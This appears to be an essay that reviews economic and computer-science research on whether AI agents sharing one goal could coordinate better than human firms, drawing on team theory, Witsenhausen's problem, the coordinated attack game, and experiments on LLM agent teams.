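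Garicano and Rayo note that Hayek and others had two reasons to prefer markets: planners can't obtain all the local knowledge, and people may have no incentive to do what the planners want. Shared values would deal with the incentives but would not give planners the missing knowledge. Oskar Lange, who took the other side, argued that a central authority could get the same results as a market and take better account of things that prices leave out, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. Dai's company run by a single AGI resembles Lange's proposal, and it would need either to collect the local knowledge or to manage without it.

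Studies of real firms suggest that local knowledge matters. According to Garicano and Rayo, Arruñada and colleagues (2001) found that car manufacturers leave more decisions to their dealers when these depend on local knowledge, as pricing and after-sales service do, and fewer when one dealer's choices affect other dealers. Acemoglu and colleagues (2007) found that firms closest to the technological frontier are more likely to decentralise, which makes sense if their staff know things that headquarters can't easily learn elsewhere.

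Bloom and colleagues (2012) found more decentralisation where people trust each other more, which suggests that bosses centralise some decisions only because they don't trust their staff. A boss whose staff were perfectly aligned might therefore delegate more. This would make better use of local knowledge, but more people would be making decisions that had to fit together.

Garicano and Rayo note that when a firm delegates decisions, a division manager may buy components that suit the division even though the company would save money by using standard ones. They say this happens because firms find it easier to reward individual results than collaboration. A manager who cared only about the company would want to use the standard component, but would first have to find out what the other divisions need and whether one component could serve them all. If the divisions buy thousands of components,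 that could take a lot of work.

Prices have limits too. Garicano and Rayo point out that coordinating entirely through prices would require people to follow a vast number of them and react immediately. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that organisations exist to get the benefits of collective action where prices fail. An AI company could use prices for some decisions and orders for others, as human firms do, but it would have to work out which decisions suit which method.

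### Prices among honest people

Economists usually explain prices by assuming that people want different things. Wentworth has argued that a price system would be useful even to agents who share a single goal, because they could use prices to decide what to produce and what to save. A member of Lightcone, the team that runs the online forum LessWrong, supported this argument with two examples.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of this person's shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about things like takeaway food and walks with friends. They later replaced the rules with a charge: each person could do anything, but had to pay the house $1 for every microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They set the rate by estimating how much harm an infection would do to each housemate and adding up the results. At $1 per microcovid, an infection counted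 as a $1 million loss to the house.

If dinner with a friend carried a risk of 50 microcovids, it cost $50. A resident would go if the dinner was worth $80 to them, but not if it was worth $20. The other housemates didn't have to judge how important the dinner was, and the resident didn't have to ask each of them how much they feared infection. Although the housemates trusted each other to report their risks honestly, the charge still saved them a great deal of negotiation.

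The second example is from work. When someone at Lightcone wants a colleague to stay late, change desks or finish something sooner, the two sometimes agree on a price. Occasionally a request seems obviously worthwhile to the person making it, but the colleague asks for much more money than expected, and the first person learns of a downside they hadn't thought of.

These examples are good evidence that honest people can have trouble learning each other's costs. They are weaker evidence about people with identical goals, because each housemate presumably cared most about their own dinners. If they had all cared equally about everyone in the house, no one would have had to pay, but residents would still have needed the number to judge whether a dinner was worth $50 of risk to the group.

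Dai did not dispute that prices can speed up a decision, but added that people with different interests have a reason to distort the price, and that this prevents some worthwhile trades. They were discussing an imaginary scheme in which a person can call on any number of copies of themselves for help. Dai said that even if finding out someone's costs is slow and expensive, this need not matter in that scheme, because the labour is free. Dai asked why shared values and unlimited free labour would not be enough to overcome the problems of human organisations, and thought that Wentworth had been too confident or had not explained enough.

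This is a fair challenge to the view that the remaining problems are unavoidable. But real AIs need computers and electricity, so their labour is not free. If half of a company's AIs were occupied with finding out what the other half needed, the company would spend a lot on coordination even if every AI was perfectly aligned.

### What a common goal makes unnecessary

In *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, Nicolai Foss complains that economists neglect coordination. The comments below it contain a useful argument about the boundary between coordination and motivation.

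A commenter called srp argued that restricting what a team member may do is no better than telling the member what to do, unless the member's interests conflict with the team's. This supports Dai, since a group with one goal would then have no use for penalties and binding contracts. But srp also thought that people are too quick to attribute every mismatch at work to a single cause. Someone may lack the necessary expertise, or two people may interpret the official priorities differently. Firms deal with these problems in ways that have little to do with incentives, and a group with shared values would still need those methods.

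Another commenter, Scott Masten, said that coordination is a problem only because of bounded rationality, meaning people's limited ability to learn things and work them out. If so, sufficiently capable AIs might not have the problem. Foss disagreed, pointing to games like the one at the dealership, where the players have no reason to prefer one option to the other and so can fail to match however intelligent they are. Greater intelligence might make coordination far easier, but it would not always prevent such failures.

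Garicano and Rayo attribute two kinds of failure to bounded rationality. One is putting people in jobs that don't match their talents, which they blame for a disaster at Spain's savings banks. The other is misunderstanding between groups that use different languages or codes, as can happen after a merger. A department often develops a shorthand that suits its own work, which saves time until it has to work with another department. Both problems could arise among AIs with the same goal if they specialised. Garicano and Rayo warn that they chose dramatic failures and treat them as parables rather than direct evidence of causes, so we can't infer from their cases how common each kind is.

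The coordination neglect that Heath and Staudenmayer describe may explain why people who are willing to cooperate so often have trouble doing so. Suppose one team designs the base of a lamp and another designs the shade. Both finish on time, but the shade is so heavy that the lamp falls over. Neither team was careless about its own part, and either would have changed its design if anyone had mentioned the weight.

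Developers might be able to build AIs without this bias, which seriously weakens the case for using coordination neglect to predict how AIs will behave. They could train an AI to check every connection between its work and other people's. But the connections would remain. A product with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might not fit together, while one with 100 parts has 4,950. An AI that never forgot to check would still have to spend time checking, or find a design in which fewer parts affect each other.

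### Gradual improvement

A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, took a position between Dai's and Hanson's. The contributor thought Hanson's sentence was about right and suggested some of the missing factors. Agents whose values match perfectly also need common knowledge that they match, common knowledge that everyone is willing to cooperate, and an understanding of what they would gain from cooperating. Smarter AIs should understand the gains better than people do, so cooperation should become easier, but the contributor expected this to happen gradually, as a continuation of existing trends.

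The contributor reasoned partly from history. Cooperation seems to have increased around the world over the last few centuries, and most new technologies have not disrupted long-running trends in how people resolve conflicts. The contributor therefore preferred to start by assuming that AI won't disrupt those trends either, then adjust for specific evidence. Dai's merger argument did not change this forecast much, mainly because it assumes that powerful AIs will have explicit utility functions.

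This is a reasonable place to start, but past technologies may be a poor guide. The telephone let people talk to more people without changing what those people wanted or letting anyone make a thousand copies of a good employee. If AIs can be copied with their goals intact, that is specific evidence that should change the forecast. The gradual view is also compatible with Dai's in the long run, since coordination costs falling by 5% a year would drop by more than 90% in 50 years.

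## How much a team loses when its members know different things

Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, set out in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*, can be used to calculate how much a group loses from having to coordinate when its members all want the same thing. Neither Dai nor Hanson tried to calculate this. Marschak and Radner define a team as a group whose members share one payoff but make separate decisions, each with different information. Their theory can also be used to calculate the value of scattered knowledge, which Hayek had described in words.

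The members of a team agree in advance on a rule for each member, which specifies what to do for each thing that member might observe. Each member then acts alone on what they can see.

### Two branches and one price

Suppose a car dealership has two branches that sell the same hatchback. At each branch, local demand makes the ideal price either $100 above or $100 below the usual one. Both are equally likely, and demand at one branch tells you nothing about demand at the other. Call the local conditions t₁ and t₂, each equal to +1 or −1 in units of $100, and the price changes that the branches choose a₁ and a₂. The dealership loses money if a price doesn't suit local demand. It also loses money if the two prices differ, because customers compare them and complain. The total loss is

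L = (a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²

where k is the importance of charging the same price. The local conditions have mean 0 and variance 1, and the results below hold for any independent conditions with that mean and variance.

If each branch ignores the other, it sets a = t. The first two terms are then zero, and the dealership loses k(t₁ − t₂)². Since (t₁ − t₂)² is 2 on average, the expected loss is 2k.

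The branches can do better without talking if each changes its price by only a fraction b of what local demand suggests, so that a = bt. The expected loss is then

2(1 − b)² + 2kb²

The expected loss is smallest when its derivative, −4(1 − b) + 4kb, is zero, which gives b = 1/(1 + k) and a minimum of 2k/(1 + k). A more complicated rule would not do better. Branch 1 knows only that branch 2's price change will be zero on average, and its best response to that is t₁/(1 + k). The same holds for branch 2. Because the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, two rules that are each the best response to the other are also the best pair.

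If the branches tell each other everything, they can choose both prices together. Setting the derivatives of L to zero gives

(a₁ − t₁) + k(a₁ − a₂) = 0
(a₂ − t₂) − k(a₁ − a₂) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between the prices, a₁ − a₂, should be (t₁ − t₂)/(1 + 2k). Each price differs from its local ideal by k times the gap, so the loss is (2k² + k) times the gap squared, or k(t₁ − t₂)²/(1 + 2k). The average loss is 2k/(1 + 2k).

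The table shows the losses for k = 4.

| | Same demand at both branches | Opposite demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch ignores the other | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Each follows the best rule without talking | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.6 |
| They share everything | 0 | 1.78 | 0.89 |

If the branches don't talk, the best rule is for each to change its price by only $20. This works almost as well as sharing everything when demand is high at one branch and low at the other. It works worse when demand is high at both, because both should then charge $100 more, but neither knows that demand is also high at the other.

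The rule saves the dealership 6.4, or 90% of the 7.11 it would save by sharing everything. Sharing everything is worth paying for only if it costs less than the remaining 0.71. If one branch reports to the other, the loss falls to 1.24, so each report is worth about 0.36. In general, sharing everything saves 2k²/((1 + k)(1 + 2k)) more than the rule does. This is close to zero when k is small and never more than 1, however important it is to charge the same price.

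The 90% figure slightly overstates the rule's benefit because the baseline is two branches that ignore each other, which is a very bad way to run them. The dealership could instead ban price changes and lose 2. Compared with a ban, the rule reduces the loss by 0.4, and communication reduces it by another 0.71.

The example can also show how much of the loss comes from different values and how much from scattered information. If the dealership rewarded each branch manager only for matching local demand, each would ignore the other and the loss would be 8. Giving the managers a common goal would save 6.4, and letting them share information would then save another 0.71, which supports Dai. If each manager instead cared about local demand and also bore half the cost of any price difference, each would make a third of the price change needed to match local demand, and the dealership would lose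 1.78. A common goal would then save only 0.18, while sharing information would still save a further 0.71, which supports Hanson.

So the answer depends on how much people are themselves affected by the harm they do to the rest of the group. Even the second case probably understates the value of a common goal, because self-interested managers would have a reason to exaggerate their local demand to pull the other branch's price towards their own.

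### When one action changes what another person sees

The pricing example is easy partly because neither branch's actions affect what the other observes. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, describe this assumption as one of the main limits of Marschak and Radner's theory. They also distinguish two standards for a team's rules. Rules are person-by-person optimal if no member could reduce the loss by changing only their own rule, and globally optimal if no combination of changes would reduce it.

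Person-by-person optimality is a Nash equilibrium for a team. In the pricing example, the only person-by-person optimal rules are also globally optimal. But other teams, such as the two agents in the querying game, can get stuck at a worse equilibrium.

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem that shows how difficult a team's task becomes when one member's action affects what another sees. The problem can be pictured as two workers trying to bring a cart to a mark on a track. The first knows exactly where the cart is, but pushing it adds to the team's loss. The second can push without adding to the loss, but sees the cart only after the first has pushed it, and through a blurry lens. In the standard version, the cart starts at a random position with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the blur adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The team's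 loss is 0.04 times the square of the distance the first worker pushes the cart, plus the square of the cart's final distance from the mark.

If the second worker knew the starting position, the first would not need to do anything and the loss would be zero. The whole loss therefore comes from the two workers knowing different things.

If the first worker never pushes, the second has to rely on the blurry view, and the loss is about 0.96. If the first pushes the cart all the way to the mark, the loss is 1. The best rule for the two branches was linear, and a linear rule here would have the first worker push the cart some fixed fraction of the way. By the formula in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026), the loss under the best linear rules is still about 0.96.

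Witsenhausen found a much better plan. The first worker pushes the cart to the nearer of two agreed spots, 5 metres to the left or right of the mark. The second worker then only needs to tell left from right, which is almost always possible despite the blur, and moves the cart exactly 5 metres back to the mark. The loss falls to 0.40, almost all of it from the first worker's pushes. By pushing the cart, the first worker also tells the second where it is, which engineers call signalling.

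Researchers have since improved on this plan. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list losses of 0.365, 0.193 and 0.170 from earlier work, and their own method reached 0.1669. Their best rule uses several stopping places, each shifting slightly with the cart's starting position. They found it by improving one worker's rule while holding the other's fixed, then swapping. Such a search can end at rules that are only person-by-person optimal. To make this less likely, they started with a version that penalized pushing 225 times as heavily, where the best plan is easy to find, and lowered the penalty in stages.

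Nobody has written down the best rule, and it may be impossible to write in any ordinary form. In an October 2026 preprint, Lu and Li offer a proof that whenever linear rules are not the best, the best rule for the first worker lies outside a very broad class of well-behaved formulas. If the cart's starting position has a standard deviation of 5 metres, linear rules are best only when pushing is penalized about a hundred times as heavily as in the standard version.

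The proof concerns only the exact best rule, so a simple rule might still come very close to it. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, studied related versions of the problem and showed that plans with fixed stopping places never lose more than a constant multiple of the lowest possible loss, whatever the costs and distances. Linear rules can be worse than the best possible rule by any factor.

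Grover and Sahai also argue that the main difficulty remains even if the workers have a separate channel for messages. This can be true only if the channel is limited or noisy, since one accurate message about the starting position would reduce the loss to zero.

More than fifty years of work on two honest agents with one simple goal has not found the best plan for them, which gives Hanson's claim some support. The example also supports Dai, who expects copies of an AI to ask each other for whatever they need, because one question and one accurate answer would be enough here.

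### Planning for two

The cart problem has only two decisions, but most joint work involves many, and each person learns new things along the way. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots on a grid trying to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. Before they set off, they can agree on a plan for how each robot should move after anything it might observe.

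The number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of steps. If a robot observes one of two things at each step, it could have any of 1,024 histories after ten steps. If it also has two possible moves, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to choose a move for each history, a number with 309 digits.

A robot working alone has just as many plans to choose from, but it can simplify the problem. It can turn its history into a list of probabilities about the state of the world and use them to decide its next move. A robot with a partner must also predict the partner's moves, which depend on what the partner has seen and how it plans to respond. The two plans must therefore work together for every pair of histories that could occur.

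Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, the online copy of a conference paper from around 2000) that planning is much harder when agents observe different things. Planning for one agent that sees only part of its surroundings is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, though it might take an enormous amount of time. Planning for two or more agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Both results assume that there are fewer steps than possible states of the world.

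Planning for two agents provably can't be done quickly, but nobody has proved the same for one agent. Bernstein and colleagues expect that any method for two agents would need doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for one. For a problem of size 10, that might mean 1,024 steps for one agent and a 309-digit number of steps for two.

Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor, with rules about which tiles can be next to each other and which tile goes in one corner. Two agents each get a random position on the floor and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, clashing tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the corner. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor. The agents learn their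 positions one binary digit at a time, so a game with only 80 such steps can have a floor with more than a trillion positions.

The puzzle becomes easy if the agents can tell each other their positions, because they can then just pick two tiles that fit together. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves more generally that if communication is free and instant, planning for a team is PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent. Sharing everything is then never a mistake, because an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. If the agents' combined observations also reveal the complete state of the world, they can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

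When sending messages carries a penalty, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. The agents may have to plan for long periods of silence, and they must also decide when a message is worth the penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein likewise found that allowing such messages could improve the team's results but did not reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. The next section covers the further problems that arise when agents are unsure whether a message has arrived.

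Dai's view therefore holds up very well if communication uses no resources, and Hanson's holds up better if it uses some. The theorems can't settle which view better describes AIs, because they treat any use of resources alike, however small. If messages took very few resources, a team could share nearly everything and come very close to the best possible result, even though finding the exact best plan would still be extremely hard.

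### What the worst case leaves out

NEXP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in its worst cases, so most of its cases could still be easy. Few companies have to do anything like agree on a trillion tiles in advance. Planning for one agent can also be intractable in the worst case, but people still manage to plan their week.

How hard a task is to plan depends heavily on its structure. If neither robot's movements or observations affect the other's, and each knows its own position, each needs to consider only where it is now and how much time is left. Goldman and Zilberstein also give two algorithms that find the best plan in polynomial time for some useful kinds of task in which agents work towards a goal. So a company can plan joint work more easily if it can divide the work so that people rarely interfere with each other, which is one reason to have divisions.

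Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that, in the worst case, approximating the best plan is as hard as finding it. But this result, too, covers only the hardest cases, and doesn't show how much a real team loses by using a sensible, quickly devised plan. In the pricing example, a complete ban on price changes lost only 0.4 more than the best rule without communication.

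Human teams face the same mathematical limits, and their members also have different values. The complexity results show that a common goal doesn't make coordination easy in every case, but they aren't evidence that AIs with a common goal would coordinate as badly as people do.

### Specialised codes

The discussion so far has assumed that receivers understand messages perfectly. They often don't when departments have their own shorthand. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) modeled the benefits and drawbacks of such codes. In their model, a salesman hears a customer's problem and describes it to an engineer. They can learn only a limited number of words, so a word may cover several problems, and the engineer has to work out which one the customer has. The model leaves out incentives, so the salesman and the engineer in effect share a goal.

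For example, suppose the staff of a car workshop can learn only two words to describe three faults. The battery is to blame 80% of the time, the gearbox 10% and the suspension 10%. Their best code has one word for a battery fault and another for the other two. The mechanic checks one possibility 80% of the time and two possibilities 20% of the time, or 1.2 on average. Crémer and colleagues prove that good codes generally use precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. If the three faults were equally common, the mechanic would check 1.67 possibilities on average, so a small vocabulary is least useful where the work is unpredictable.

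Now suppose a second workshop opens in the countryside, where the suspension is to blame 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Its best code has a word just for suspension faults, and its mechanic also checks 1.2 possibilities on average. If both workshops have to use the same two words, the average across the two rises by 29%, to 1.55, whichever workshop's code they adopt.

In return, the workshops can help each other. Suppose each workshop gets no customers on 25% of days, one on 50% and two on 25%, and each mechanic can serve one a day. Working separately, the two mechanics serve 1.5 customers a day in total. If a busy workshop can send its second customer to an idle one, they serve 1.625, or 8% more. The company should merge the codes only if the extra customers are worth more than the extra checking. The case for merging is stronger when the workshops see similar faults, because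 a common code then fits both well.

A compromise with many dialects works badly. In the model, an engineer who deals with two salesmen should use the same vocabulary with both, because every word that is useful with only one of them takes the place of a word that could be useful with both. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong to be realistic, but think the benefits of additional dialects fall steeply. The company can instead hire a manager to translate between units that keep their own codes. This avoids the extra checking within each unit, but the company has to pay the manager.

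It can be dangerous when two groups use the same word differently. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues, drawing on Scott Snook's account, note that the air force understood "aircraft" to include helicopters and the army did not. The army pilots therefore did not think an order about aircraft applied to them, and the air force pilots did not expect to meet American helicopters.

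A common code can also make work easier. At the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, scientists and engineers from different departments had trouble understanding each other. In 2002 and 2003 the institute developed a shared vocabulary based on statistical quality control, then reorganised its large projects around mixed teams. Crémer and colleagues report that coordination improved and that managers spent less time on it. Their evidence is an interview with the institute's director of sequencing operations, and the reorganisation may have helped as much as the vocabulary did.

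The model supports Hanson more directly than the complexity results do. Williamson attributed the limits of firms to conflicting aims and unenforceable promises. In this model nobody has conflicting aims, yet a company can still do better by keeping two units separate. A company run by AIs with the same goal would face the same choice if its specialists needed different vocabularies and could learn only a limited number of words.

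How much this matters depends on that limit. If the workshop staff could learn three words instead of two, they could name every fault exactly, and the two workshops could share a code without any extra checking.

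## Whether agents with one goal can be sure of acting together

An agent that sends a message often can't tell whether it arrived. Agents with the same goal may therefore hesitate to carry out even a good plan. Computer scientists and economists have studied this problem through a story about two generals.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army hold separate hills above an enemy. If both attack at once they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, A and B, haven't agreed on a time and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too.

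Suppose A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives, but B can't be sure that it did and so can't be sure that A will attack. If A confirms the confirmation, A will have the same doubt about that message. Each delivery adds one more level of "A knows that B knows", but the generals always need another level.

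Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no other plan would work either. Suppose one did, and consider the attack that follows the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message gets lost. Both would then attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. A plan that needed no messages would avoid this contradiction, but then B would never have heard of the attack.

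The story comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray, and Halpern and Moses draw two general results from it. If a plan guarantees that the generals only ever attack together, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. And if any message might get lost, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. Some facts do become common knowledge without messages, such as the time when everyone can see the same clock. Generals who had agreed in advance to attack at five o'clock could therefore attack together, but they can't use an unreliable messenger to reach a new agreement with complete certainty.

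The proof doesn't assume that the generals want different things, so it applies to a team with one goal, however intelligent its members are. This seems to support Hanson's claim that agents with the same values can coordinate poorly. But the proof shows only that the generals can't be certain of acting together, and it doesn't distinguish a plan that fails once in a million attempts from one that always fails.

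### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) considered players who will take a risk if the odds are good but can still fail to act. Morris and Shin (1996) retell this game with the two generals in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*.

Suppose the enemy is unprepared 80% of the time, and only A learns whether it is. If it is unprepared, A sends B a message. B automatically confirms it, A automatically confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If both generals attack an unprepared enemy, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a prepared enemy, loses 2. A general who stays put gets 0, whatever the other does. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if a general is more than two-thirds sure it will succeed.

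If B hears nothing, either the enemy is prepared (20% probability) or A's message got lost (0.8%). That makes the enemy about 96% likely to be prepared, so B stays put.

Now suppose that A has sent the first message and received no reply. Either A's message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and B's reply got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that A's own message got lost is

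0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) = 1 / (2 − 0.01) ≈ 50.25%

In that case B has heard nothing and will stay put. A is therefore at most 49.75% sure that B will attack, which is not enough, so A stays put too.

If B received the first message but no answer to its confirmation, the confirmation is again slightly more likely than not to have got lost. In that case A would stay put, so B does too. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so the generals never attack, even if a thousand messages have arrived. A more reliable messenger wouldn't help, because the chance that a general's last message got lost would still be just over half.

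According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and it can also arise with more than two players. But it depends on how the players communicate. Morris and Shin show that the generals can do well if A sends one message and B never replies, because A is then 99% sure that the message arrived, which is enough to justify attacking. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can again act together if messages get lost rarely enough. Endless confirmations do harm because a general becomes much less confident when one is missing.

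### When both generals share the penalty

In Rubinstein's game, a general who attacks alone is defeated and penalized, but the one who stays on the hill loses nothing. Members of a team with one goal would both count the defeat as a loss, and Morris and Shin show that this changes the result.

Suppose each general's rule is to attack if they sent or received the first message. The table shows their payoffs when A has sent a message and received no reply.

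| | A's message got lost (50.25%) | B's reply got lost (49.75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks | −2 | 1 | −0.51 |
| A stays put | 0 | −2 | −0.99 |

A expects a loss either way, but attacking is better because B might attack alone if A stays put. B can therefore count on A to attack, so B can attack as soon as the first message arrives. This prevents the chain of doubts that stopped the generals before.

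When the enemy is unprepared, the rule succeeds 99% of the time and leaves A to attack alone the other 1%. The team gets 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 on average, compared with 1 if messages never got lost. If A waited for a confirmation before attacking, the average would fall slightly, to 0.96. Sending two messengers by different routes would be better. If their risks are independent, both get lost only once in 10,000 attempts, and the average rises to 0.9997, so the team loses very little by never being certain that both will attack.

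This is good evidence for Dai's side, with two qualifications. First, never attacking is still a Nash equilibrium, as working locally is in the querying game, so the generals need to agree on the better rule before they separate. Second, Morris and Shin point out that the generals would succeed even with separate penalties if they could commit to a rule in advance, so a binding promise can partly substitute for a shared goal.

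The other qualification is that some failures are much worse than losing 2. If the penalty for a lone attack were 99, a 1% chance of losing the message would reduce the expected gain to zero. Morris and Shin add that computer scientists often want a guarantee about how badly a system can perform, which a good average doesn't provide.

Uncertain timing gives a similar result. If every message arrives, but takes either no time or one second, and the generals have no common clock, the attack never becomes common knowledge. With separate penalties, each general wants to wait until the other has probably started, so neither ever attacks. A team can have each general attack as soon as he learns that the enemy is unprepared, which leaves one of them fighting alone for at most a second.

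Morris and Shin also warn that coordination is much harder when there are many possible actions. In their example, the generals meet at weekends somewhere along a street with an outdoor bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One lives there and can see the weather, while the other relies on a forecast that is right, say, 99% of the time. Each general's payoff depends on the distance between them and on where the *other* one goes, so each chooses a spot only to be close to the other. On a dry day, the local general stands slightly towards the restaurant in case the forecast was wrong. The visitor expects this and moves slightly too, and they keep adjusting to each other until both ignore the weather.

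This problem also comes from the separate payoffs. If both generals cared about the sum of the two payoffs in Morris and Shin's formulas, each could choose where to go by following the weather or the forecast. They would get 0.97 on average, compared with 0 if they ignored the weather and 1 with a perfect forecast.

### Choosing between equally good plans

The generals can do well because they have agreed on a rule. Agents who have never met may not have agreed on one, so they can clash like drivers who follow different traffic rules.

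Agents with the same goal can still fail to act together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who must each pull one of ten levers without talking. Both get a reward of 1 if they pull the same lever, and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so the strangers can only choose at random, and they match a tenth of the time.

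Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Two people who could talk would never choose it. But strangers who each pick one of the nine better levers match only a ninth of the time and get 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that each can expect the other to single out, so if both reason this way, they get 0.9.

AI systems that learn by practising with themselves tend to miss this. Hu and colleagues trained agents this way, and the two agents in each pair learned to pull the same lever, one of the nine better ones. Agents from separate training runs failed to coordinate when paired. The researchers then used a method they call other-play, which shuffles the levers differently for each partner during training, so that a habit such as "always pull the fourth lever" earns little reward. These agents chose the 0.9 lever and succeeded with partners they had not trained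 with.

Even developers who all use other-play may build agents that fail to coordinate with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two agents choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice. If they match the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works perfectly, and other-play gives no reason to prefer one, so an agent that repeats will fail with an agent that switches.

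If the agents choose different levers the first time, they could still succeed by both using the lever that one of them chose. But agents that follow the same rule have no way to decide whose choice to use. If each switches to the other's lever, they fail to match again.

### Whether copies escape the problem

Two exact copies of an AI that receive the same information and make no random choices will always pull the same lever, so they would get a payoff of 1 in either version of Hu and colleagues' game. Identical reasoning is less helpful when the copies need to do different things, because if there are two jobs to do, both copies will pick the same one.

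Choosing at random helps only a little. If ten copies each choose one of ten jobs at random, they have about a 0.04% chance of covering all ten, and on average they leave three or four undone. Numbering the copies solves the problem, because copy 3 can take job 3, but somebody has to assign the numbers, and all the copies need the same list of jobs.

Copies of today's language models don't always make matching choices, even when they should. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing anything, but the players haven't agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5, while a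 guess based on a light that could mean either animal averages 0.

Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each justified its choice as the natural one. Some models that wrote programs to play the game relied on alphabetical order. This convention is fragile because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself, but models generally performed worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but with this information it did so only about 5% of the time. It now nearly always turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. The models behaved as if they and their copies had a reliable convention when they didn't.

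Newer models aren't consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did remove it more often when they reasoned more. With a short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall. In some other games, the same instruction made them too cautious, and they took the safe option when they could have worked out a convention as they played.

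These results suggest that AIs may have trouble coordinating when they cannot communicate. They are weaker evidence against Dai, who expects copies to ask each other for what they need. A single message that the light means a cat would have let the players earn 10.

### AI teams as distributed computer systems

Agents that can talk to each other may still interfere with each other's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with networks of computers working on one job. In both, each member sees only part of the job, works at the same time as the others, learns about their progress through messages, and sometimes makes mistakes.

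Some limits on such teams have nothing to do with misunderstanding. If a fraction p of the work can be done in parallel, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup from s agents:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can work up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only up to 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. The rest of the work has to be done one step at a time.

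Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the further losses from poor coordination by giving coding projects with 20 subtasks to teams of up to five agents. All the agents in a team used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The researchers assigned each subtask to an agent in advance in one experiment, and let the agents exchange messages and choose their own subtasks in the other.

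| | Researchers assigned the subtasks | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |

The teams that chose their own subtasks were typically slower than a single agent. Two agents would edit the same file at once, and one would overwrite the other's work without either noticing. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started a subtask before anyone had completed the work it depended on. They sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. Larger teams used more computing power but weren't any faster.

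Fixed assignments also had a disadvantage, because fast agents couldn't take over work from slow ones. In each round, the typical gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.6 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.4 seconds when the agents chose their own work. This loss was small compared with the damage from conflicting edits.

These agents had the same task, came from the same model and could talk freely, so the experiment supports Hanson's claim quite directly. A simple division of labour also removed much of the trouble. But the researchers had designed the projects and already knew which subtasks depended on which. On most real projects, somebody would have to find that out, often after the work has started, and the measured speeds don't include the time this would take.

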